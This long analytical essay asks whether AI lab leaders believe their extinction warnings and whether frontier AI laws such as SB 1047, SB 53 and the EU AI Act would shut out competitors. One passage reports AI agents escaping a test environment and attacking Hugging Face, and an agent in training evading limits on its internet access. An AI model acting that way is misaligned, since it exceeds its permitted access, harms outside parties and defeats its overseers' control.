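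Alexander goes too far in saying that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. The survey's median answer was 10%, but the question had no deadline. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), which is a much more alarming estimate. Safety staff at the labs may know more, or the labs may attract people who were already worried. But Alexander's argument requires only enough concern among outsiders to show that the fear has a source other than the companies' interests.

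A more recent survey, of 103 researchers, is too small to settle much. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews, an online publication, questioned them in the first days of October 2026. Of those surveyed, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, which is compatible with thinking a disaster quite possible.

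Alexander also cites the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Bengio has said he regrets his life's work. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023. The third, LeCun, says he isn't worried, and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Anyone who discounts Amodei's opinion because of his shares should discount LeCun's too.

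### Staff who left, and some who stayed

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. He then started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and Alexander reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on safety, also left OpenAI, in 2021, to found a nonprofit. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

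Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars in equity. He had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of gambling with humanity's future. His account is useful because he is hostile to the labs and would have had every reason to report it if he had heard colleagues laugh about the danger in private. He wrote instead that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. According to the L.A. Times, he complained that the two companies downplay how powerful their systems may become. If Coxon is right, the labs understate what their staff believe, which is the opposite of what Andreessen suspects.

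Such testimony is limited evidence of what the lab leaders believe. Coxon was describing the people who build AI in general, and did not claim to know what Altman or Amodei believes. Giving up equity is good evidence that an employee believes the warnings, but much weaker evidence that a boss who kept his equity believes them too.

Employees who stay have more obvious reasons to agree with their employers, and some admit it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His colleague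 Mary Phuong invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and SMARTmania notes that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can show that such beliefs exist inside the labs but not how common they are.

### Delays, pauses and a weaker pledge

A sacrifice is evidence of belief only if someone without the belief would have been unlikely to make it. Anthropic's recent delays partly meet this test. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted better security around the model's weights and better alignment. A chief executive with no fear of extinction might also have ordered the security work, because it protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft. Self-interest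 explains the alignment work less easily, though customers also prefer models that behave well.

Tech Trenches, a blog hostile to the company, objects that no outsider can verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The blog also points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its S-1, the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. The S-1 listed the delay among the risk factors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. The blog's author complains that Anthropic presented the same fact to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership.

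The complaint about publicity is fair, but the filing makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. The blog's author also concedes that some date probably did move. The prospectus shows that Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei's essay. It is harder to say whether the delay cost Anthropic anything. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the news, but index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway, so the rise is weak evidence about the delay's effect.

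The blog's author also argues from timing, because every warning from Anthropic this year has come close to a product launch or a financing event. This argument is weaker than it looks. By the blog's own dates, Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November. Every day from 22 September to the end of November was within seventeen days of one of these events, so any warning published in that period would have been close to one.

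Anthropic gave up more with Mythos, a model it said in April 2026 was too dangerous to release to the public. Amodei has said that the company held it back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company that cared only about revenue would have been tempted to sell sooner. But the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own, and a company might also withhold a dangerous product for fear of lawsuits.

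OpenAI's pauses came under heavier pressure. In July a swarm of its agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused again, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions were surely expensive, but any company whose product had just broken into another firm's computers would stop and look for the fault, whatever its chief executive thought about extinction. The incidents are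 better evidence that AI systems can escape control than that Altman worries about it.

One decision by Anthropic, however, is evidence against its leaders' sincerity. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new safety policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This makes the commitment much weaker, because it no longer applies when a rival catches up, which is when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

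Some people who share the fear draw a harsher conclusion. In November Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it in research to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, these waits would total 84 days. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, whatever competitors do. Sacks, who is far less worried, has also demanded that the labs slow down unilaterally.

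Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be made safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His answer is coherent, and many people who fear AI accept some form of it. But someone who believes both that AI is terribly dangerous and that he must stay near the front can justify almost anything a profit-seeking company would do, so his conduct is a poor test of his beliefs. The delays and the Mythos decision are modest evidence that Amodei believes his warnings, while the weakened pledge is modest evidence against it. The record from before Anthropic existed is more informative than any of these.

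### Sincere and self-interested at once

Alexander's third argument, that the plots would be dumb, has some merit. A chief executive who tells the public that his product might kill them invites protests, hostile laws and nervous customers. The heads of richer companies, who also have positions to defend, have mostly avoided such warnings. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI that matches human abilities, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has long dismissed such fears. If frightening people were an obviously good way to keep out competitors, these men would probably have tried it.

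Yet executives sometimes do foolish things, and warning of catastrophe may not have been so foolish. Anthropic did it for years, and its stock-market value is still enormous. More importantly, the argument counts only against the claim that lab leaders plotted to create fear. The exploitation version of the charge does not require anyone to have planned or faked the fear. A company that already employs frightened people only has to notice which remedy would suit it best.

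Alexander's evidence refutes the version of the charge in which the leaders are lying. But a lab leader who believes the warnings can still profit from regulation, just as Yandle's bootleggers would still profit from the Sunday closing law if they became devout Baptists. Altman's fear predates his company, so the company cannot have caused it, but the company may have influenced which rules he now thinks wise. People find it easy to believe in a remedy that also makes them rich, and they are usually sincere.

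Amodei's own theory makes the two motives especially hard to separate. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He writes that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company, and he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. On this view, Anthropic's commercial success helps the world survive. If Amodei is wholly sincere, he has a moral reason as well as a financial one to favour rules that keep Anthropic in front, and he would probably argue for them more persuasively than a cynic could.

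## Whether the proposed rules would keep competitors out

Anyone can test whether the rules would keep competitors out by reading them, estimating the cost of compliance and looking at the effects of similar rules in other industries. The charge is fairly weak against the American state laws, because they require very little of small developers. It is stronger against rules that an open-weight developer could not obey no matter how much it spent.

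### When a new firm enters the market

Suppose a company is deciding whether to train a model and sell access to it. Let π be the profit it expects before paying for capital and compliance. The capital cost, K, covers chips, data and the training run. The compliance cost, F, is the same for a large firm as for a small one. The company enters the market if

π > K + F

F changes the decision only for a company whose profit after K would be less than F. This is how a cost that every firm pays can still raise rivals' costs.

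The figures below are illustrative. F is $10 million, about what twenty specialists would cost at $500,000 each with overheads.

| Annual revenue | Expected profit (π) | Capital cost (K) | Gain with no rule | Gain if every firm pays F | Gain if firms with revenue up to $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $5 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | $1.99 billion | $1.99 billion |
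| $500 million | $150 million | $130 million | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $20 million | $12 million | $8 million | $4 million | −$6 million | $4 million |

Without an exemption, the smallest company stays out of the market. If it would have taken $15 million of the largest company's profits, the rule leaves the largest company $5 million better off. If it would have taken only $3 million, the rule leaves the largest company $7 million worse off.

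With the exemption, the small company enters after all and the large one has paid $10 million for nothing.

A rule can also reduce π. If a government might block the finished model, a company risks spending K and earning nothing. A 10% chance of that would reduce the middle company's expected profit by $15 million, which is more than F, and an exemption from paperwork would not remove that loss.

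### What the laws require, and of whom

This argument is mostly about five measures. The strictest American one was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. California enacted a milder law, *SB 53*, in 2025 (text reproduced by the tracking site GovBuddy). New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

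| Measure | Coverage threshold | Main duties of the companies it covers most fully | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, annual outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first harmful or imminently dangerous violation, 30% for later ones |
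| California SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two thresholds as SB 53 | As in SB 53, but incident reports within 72 hours, a filed disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million |
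| Illinois SB 315 | Fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Largely as in California and New York, plus an annual outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Strictest duties for general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations; no revenue exemption | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, security, incident reports, technical documentation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

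An "operation" here is a single step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 also regulated data centres capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a centre of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

When California's legislators passed SB 1047, probably no model on the market had crossed its threshold. The current state laws place OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the upper tier. Meta and xAI also pass the revenue test, because the laws count the revenue of affiliated companies. They join the upper tier once they train a large enough model. A smaller rival, such as the French developer Mistral, stays out until its revenue for the previous calendar year exceeds $500 million.

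A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns less than this has fairly light duties in California and New York. When it releases a model, it must publish a report, which could fit on one page, giving its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the intended uses and any general restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also lets whistleblowers sue if the company retaliates against them. But both states reserve the civil penalties in the table for the larger companies, so a smaller developer that failed to publish its report would not face the $1 million fine.

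These laws do not cover most start-ups. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models fall outside New York's Act. California's definitions also exclude a start-up that adjusts someone else's large model. Although the original training run counts toward the model's size, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold.

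New York's original test was harsher on challengers with large budgets but little revenue. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains that the test covered a developer that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. An earlier New York State Senate text also counted models made by distillation, a cheap way to train a model on a more powerful model's answers. The amended Act replaces both provisions with the revenue test.

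This change helps the newcomers that the labs have most reason to fear. A start-up with billions from investors but nothing to sell falls in the lower tier, however large its training runs. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without releasing a product. A frontier lab that wanted to keep out such competitors would not choose a revenue test. The test is a defect for safety, because a model can be dangerous before its maker earns anything.

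### What compliance costs beside a training run

The audit required by Illinois is probably the most expensive new duty in the three state laws. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the law the first in the United States to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would pay for an audit every year. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists other duties, including a published framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments.

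There are few careful public estimates of what such duties cost a frontier developer. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. But those figures concern uses such as screening job applicants, which the Act regulates separately from general-purpose models. They help little in estimating the cost of testing whether a general-purpose model can assist in making a biological weapon.

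Training costs are better known. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, and a report that Microsoft spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI's models. The illustrative $10 million for compliance would be less than a tenth of the training cost and less than 1% of the supercomputer's cost. Even if compliance cost $30 million, a start-up hoping to match OpenAI would have more trouble paying for chips than for auditors. Vipra and Korinek also list scarce engineers and private data as obstacles, neither of which the state laws create.

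Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A company must report an incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but it can use much of the same framework for all three states, so complying in all of them need not cost three times as much as complying in one. This weakens the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, at least for laws about catastrophic risk.

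But the established labs have another advantage. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. So Anthropic and OpenAI had little new to write, while a company that reaches the upper tier later may have to start from scratch. In the entry condition, F is close to zero for the incumbent because it has already paid most of it. A large company could support such a law at almost no cost to itself, and would benefit even if the law burdened future rivals only slightly.

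Developers must also explain how their frameworks incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". Vipra and Korinek note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, partly to identify best practices. The firms most able to shape the consensus are therefore already in the market. So far this is a minor advantage, because the law obliges a company to describe its approach and keep to its own framework, and a newcomer can write a cheaper one than Anthropic's.

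Erick Erickson's September 2026 column for Townhall gives a short conservative statement of the effect version. It applies the fixed-cost argument to audits and contrasts them with liability, which grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. Erickson discloses at the end that Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

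The argument about audits is right in general but does not apply to the Illinois law, which requires them only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The column also describes a hypothetical federal approval process based on model size, in which "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". If the threshold determines who needs approval, Anthropic has to apply and a start-up below it does not. The argument would work only if a company needed a large model to qualify for a licence, which would make little sense as a safety rule. Liability is not obviously better for start-ups than an audit from which they are exempt, because a large firm can survive a judgment that would bankrupt a small one.

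### Who could lose despite an exemption

A company just below the line has a reason not to grow. In the illustrative example, a firm with exactly $500 million in revenue pays nothing, but with one more dollar it owes $10 million. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs another $50 million in revenue to make up that amount. Some companies might delay a product or sell themselves to a larger firm. But a firm that expects to double its revenue in a year will not hold back its growth to avoid the charge, so the loss falls mainly on companies that are growing slowly.

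The deadline could hurt such a company more than the expense. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large. Few auditors have experience with frontier models. A California State Assembly committee delayed a proposed audit requirement until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. If auditors remain scarce, they may spend most of their time on their biggest customers. Legislators could reduce both the expense and the time pressure by phasing in duties as revenue rises and allowing a first audit after a full year, without exempting anyone permanently.

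Dean Ball, a policy researcher, objects to thresholds for a different reason. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a fixed threshold set at today's frontier will come to cover many more models, and eventually smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Computing gets cheaper, so a start-up may be able to afford a training run that only Google could afford a few years earlier. Dickinson adds that agencies often fail to update rules because revising them has become laborious.

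This objection is strongest against the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower than California's and has no revenue exemption. Mistral has probably crossed it already. A European company with modest sales can therefore face the same strict duties as Google, although the Act's recitals call for simpler ways for small firms to comply. The objection is weaker in the American states, where a small company that crosses the compute line takes on only the light duties. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its compute figure from 2027, but the $100 million cost test would have remained, adjusted for inflation. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

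Ball also points out that developers are getting more capability from the same amount of computing, by his estimate about 400% more a year. This favours newcomers, because a company that can match a rival with less computing may stay below the law's computing threshold. That is good for competition but may be bad for safety, since the law could miss a model as dangerous as the ones it covers.

#### Developers of open-weight models

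Meta can easily afford an auditor. According to Erickson's column, its profit for 2025 was more than $60 billion, and its open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If Meta is the rival that the labs want to hold back, as the column suggests, compliance costs would do little to achieve that. A duty that involves controlling copies of a model would be much more effective, because strangers already have the weights of Meta's models and Meta cannot change that by spending money.

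Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove a model's safeguards with very little computing. A rule that demands permanent control is therefore like an infinite F in the entry condition for an open-weight model. The developer can then enter the market only with a closed model or with an open one too weak to be dangerous.

SB 1047 might have prevented a developer from lawfully publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model, however much it spent on testing. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "covered model derivatives" from causing critical harm, and these included unmodified copies and copies that people had combined with other software. It also prohibited the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause such harm. The bill's shutdown requirement, however, covered only models and copies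 that the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

The bill's supporters could fairly answer that this was the purpose. "Critical harm" meant harms such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. If a published model could help someone cause such harm, part of the danger is that nobody can recall it. The bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and it held closed models to the same standard of unreasonable risk. By contrast, the Texas weight limit that Stigler described depended on whether a truck competed with the railways, even though this made no difference to the damage the truck did to the road.

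A rule that affects open-weight developers more than others isn't necessarily protectionist, because the models it stops may be dangerous enough to justify it. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change. A legislator who agreed with him might reasonably have opposed SB 1047 and might support a similar bill later.

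SB 53 mostly avoids the problem. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the developer must release a transparency report, and a large developer must also explain how it reduces catastrophic risk. But the law does not require anyone to withdraw copies. Its security requirement covers only "unreleased model weights", and developers have 15 days to report most incidents after discovering them. An open-weight company can meet all of these requirements. The EU Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which include the largest open ones.

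#### Start-ups that build on open models

A rule can hurt a start-up even if the start-up is exempt from it. Many small companies adapt an open-weight model instead of paying to train their own. If a law led Meta to stop publishing its best weights, those companies would have to use an older model or pay for access to a closed one. In the illustrative table, the smallest company expects to make a $4 million profit when it is exempt. If access to a closed model cost $5 million, it would expect to lose $1 million and would stay out of the market. Companies that did pay for access would be paying the labs that sell closed models, so a law that discouraged open weights could be more profitable for those labs than one that burdened start-ups with paperwork.

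Exempting the start-up would not help here. The size of the loss depends on how many open-weight developers the law deters and how good the remaining open models are. A rule that stopped only the few most dangerous releases would leave most start-ups with plenty of models to build on, but one that deterred all open models within a year or two of the frontier could give the labs a large new group of customers. In this case, Andreessen's complaints about start-ups and open source are the same, and they are stronger than the complaint about lawyers.

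### Evidence from airlines, banks and privacy law

The American laws are too new for anyone to know how they affect competition. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027. Rules in older industries offer some evidence, though each resembles a different kind of AI rule.

The critics' favourite example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Erickson's column also cites. Stigler observed that the board had admitted no new trunk airline since 1938, and this remained true until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. The board had no authority over airlines that flew within a single state, so its cost to passengers can be estimated by comparing fares. *Is Regulation Necessary?*, a 1965 article by Michael Levine, did this. The lowest fare between Los Angeles and San Francisco, where an airline outside the board's control competed, was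 a little over $11. Between Boston and Washington, a somewhat longer route that only board-approved airlines served, it was more than $24. The difference is large, though a comparison of two routes cannot separate the effect of regulation from differences in weather or traffic.

The airline example is strong evidence against letting a regulator decide whether a market needs another competitor. None of the five AI measures in the table gives a regulator that power. The closest is New York's requirement that a large developer file a disclosure statement and pay its share before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. This somewhat resembles a licence, but under the statute the right to operate depends on filing and paying, and the developer does not have to show that New York needs another competitor. The airline example is more relevant to proposals for the federal government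 to approve AI models as it approves aircraft, though its relevance there depends on whether the regulator would judge safety or the state of the market.

Banking offers a closer comparison for the cost of compliance. In *How Are Small Banks Faring Under Dodd-Frank?* (2014), Hester Peirce, Ian Robinson and Thomas Stratmann surveyed about 200 small banks on the law that Andreessen cites. The median number of compliance staff had risen from one to two. Another employee is a noticeable expense for a bank with a few dozen staff but would be negligible for JPMorgan. However, many of the banks disliked the law they were reporting on, and the survey had no comparison group to show how much they would have spent without it.

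New banks also became very rare after the financial crisis, though more than 100 a year had opened before it. In *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2014), the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich modelled how bank entry had responded to economic conditions in the past, then compared the model's prediction with what happened. They found that at least 75% of the fall would have occurred without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and demand was weak. Low π therefore did more than high F to reduce entry. Regulation could still have caused up to a quarter of the decline, which is a serious effect but much smaller than Andreessen's story suggests.

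The lesson only partly applies to AI. Small banks paid many of the new costs, whereas the state AI laws spare small developers most of theirs. Ball's worry that a threshold will catch more and more firms is reasonable, but legislators can raise the threshold if they want to. Dodd-Frank applied its toughest supervision to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion.

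The best evidence for the effect version of the charge, that the rules would keep competitors out, comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, they calculated that the law would reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

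These numbers are startling but less certain than they look. The law applied to the whole store at once, so the study relies heavily on the timing of the changes, and anything else that happened to apps in 2018 could have contributed. The estimate of lost benefits also depends on the model's assumptions. Still, the fall in entry was so large that it would be hard to attribute it all to coincidence.

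Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied a different market in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracking the outside vendors that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, which raised concentration in the vendor market by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect on advertising vendors lasted.

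Vipra and Korinek note that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had cited the GDPR as a template for AI regulation. Critics have good reason to be suspicious of this. But the GDPR covers even a one-person app developer that handles Europeans' personal data, and such a developer may have had almost no revenue to pay for advice. SB 53 does not cover that developer. The app study is therefore a reason to worry about what might happen if legislators extended frontier duties to every AI company, but it is weak evidence about a law that covers a handful of rich ones.

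The vendor study is harder to dismiss, because websites chose to drop their small suppliers without a regulator ordering them to. A hospital or bank buying an AI model might similarly prefer, or even insist on, a seller with a published framework and a clean audit, even though the law exempts smaller companies from both. The pressure should be weaker than under the GDPR, which made websites answer for how they shared visitors' data, because SB 53 does not penalise customers for their choice of model.

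## What the labs and their critics have lobbied and paid for

If the exploitation version of the charge is right, we would expect the frontier labs to have lobbied for strict rules to hold back competitors, and to have lobbied hardest when rivals were catching up, because such rules would be most useful then. The alternative hypothesis, which fits the views of the critics on the left, is that a lab praises regulation in general but resists each specific duty because complying costs money.

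A company's support for a mild law does little to distinguish the two hypotheses, since the company could want a barrier to competitors, hope to prevent a harsher law, or think the law is sensible. The record on strict bills mostly supports the rival hypothesis, at least for OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic's record doesn't fit either hypothesis well.

### Positions on five measures

The table shows where four AI companies and Andreessen's firm stood on the EU AI Act, three state bills and the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected in 2025. The EU entries include positions on the code of practice, a voluntary 2025 document that helps developers of general-purpose models show they comply with the Act. A dash means no clear public position.

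| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Lobbied in 2022 against treating general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the code | Signed the code | Lobbied to put the strictest duties on firms that apply the models; signed the code, with complaints | Refused to sign the code | — |
| SB 1047 | Opposed | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed, and campaigned against it |
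| SB 53 | Asked California to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead | Endorsed | — | Called it a positive step once it was law | Critical |
| RAISE Act | Welcomed it after the governor signed, and asked for a federal law | At first worried about smaller companies; welcomed it after the governor signed | — | — | Opposed |
| 2025 moratorium | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | Supported |

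SB 1047 is the most informative of these, because it came close to the kind of law the labs would want if the exploitation version were true. It covered only the models that were most expensive to train, and it might have stopped Meta from publishing the weights of its best models. OpenAI and Google had a good deal to gain from that because they sell access to closed models, but both opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024 that Congress should handle frontier AI and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener answered that the letter did not criticise a single provision.

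The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 even though the bill covered a very narrow class of models. It contrasts this opposition with the companies' friendlier dealings with the federal government, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that same month.

OpenAI's next big request to the federal government was for regulatory relief. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) reports that the company proposed this in March 2025, in return for collaborating with the government. The request weakens one possible defence of the exploitation version, that OpenAI wanted its barrier from Congress because Congress could impose one on the whole country. A company that had been hoping for a federal licence would be unlikely to start by asking for relief.

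In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted the state to punish companies mainly after a catastrophe, instead of policing their safety plans beforehand, and to drop a proposed new state agency. Legislators accepted many of these changes. In an August letter, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he said he was not certain. The July letter seems to fit the rival hypothesis, because Anthropic was asking for a weaker law, but the August letter doesn't, because the bill still had serious penalties and joining the opposition would have been easier.

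The labs' positions on the two milder state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are less revealing. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a few weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI wrote to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU code or an agreement with the federal testing centre. This would have saved OpenAI some paperwork and slightly favoured companies that already had such arrangements, although a newcomer could have signed the EU code too. When New York was considering the first version of RAISE, Anthropic's Jack Clark said it might be a risk to smaller companies, a concern that fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic wants to get rid of them.

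The moratorium is a good test of a simple form of the charge, that the largest companies welcome state laws because small ones can't cope with them. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*, which relays a later Financial Times report, also says that AI companies tried and failed to get Congress to ban state regulation. These companies evidently expected to lose more from the state laws than they would gain from any harm to rivals. Anthropic was the exception, and Sacks's accusation against it at least fits the direction of its lobbying.

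### What the companies asked for in private

Private letters to legislators can be more useful evidence than public ones, which are also written for voters and journalists. In June 2023 TIME published a document that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous September. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its leading language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although people might use it in high-risk ways. TIME obtained the document while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for regulation. On that tour he said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then said a few days later that it had no plans to leave.

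OpenAI's argument had some basis, since a model that writes poems for one customer and screens job applicants for another is hard to place in a single risk category. The document also dates from before ChatGPT, when few people outside the industry were thinking about general-purpose models. But it shows OpenAI resisting a specific duty in private some months before its chief executive publicly asked for strict rules, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

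According to TIME, Google and Microsoft had also lobbied European officials to place the strictest duties on companies that apply a model to a risky purpose, instead of on the company that built it. Neither hypothesis fully explains this, because the lab escapes a duty that then falls on the hospital or start-up using the model. A large company can therefore raise other firms' costs by weakening a rule, a possibility that Andreessen's account of cartels leaves out.

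In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked AI policy experts what capture might look like. One described removing requirements from developers of general-purpose models while keeping them for deployers. Another cited industry efforts to widen the EU AI Act's open-source exemption and raise its computing threshold. These changes would have helped some of the companies that complain of capture. Andreessen wanted a broad exemption for open models, and Meta would have gained a great deal from one.

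### Altman on licences, 2023 to 2026

Altman's May 2023 testimony to a Senate subcommittee is the best evidence for the exploitation version. He said Congress should create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. When a senator asked about his pay, he said he had no equity in OpenAI.

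Altman did ask the senators to exempt small companies and open-source projects. A week later OpenAI said in its post *Governance of superintelligence* that licences and audits should not apply below a significant threshold of capability. So the licence Altman proposed would have bound OpenAI before almost anyone else. It would have protected OpenAI only from companies near the frontier, but OpenAI has most reason to fear those competitors, so the exemption does not disprove the charge against him.

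By May 2025 Altman had abandoned the idea. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, Senator Ted Cruz asked him what would happen if developers needed government approval before releasing a model. Altman said it would be disastrous. He now favoured a light federal framework that would not slow the industry down.

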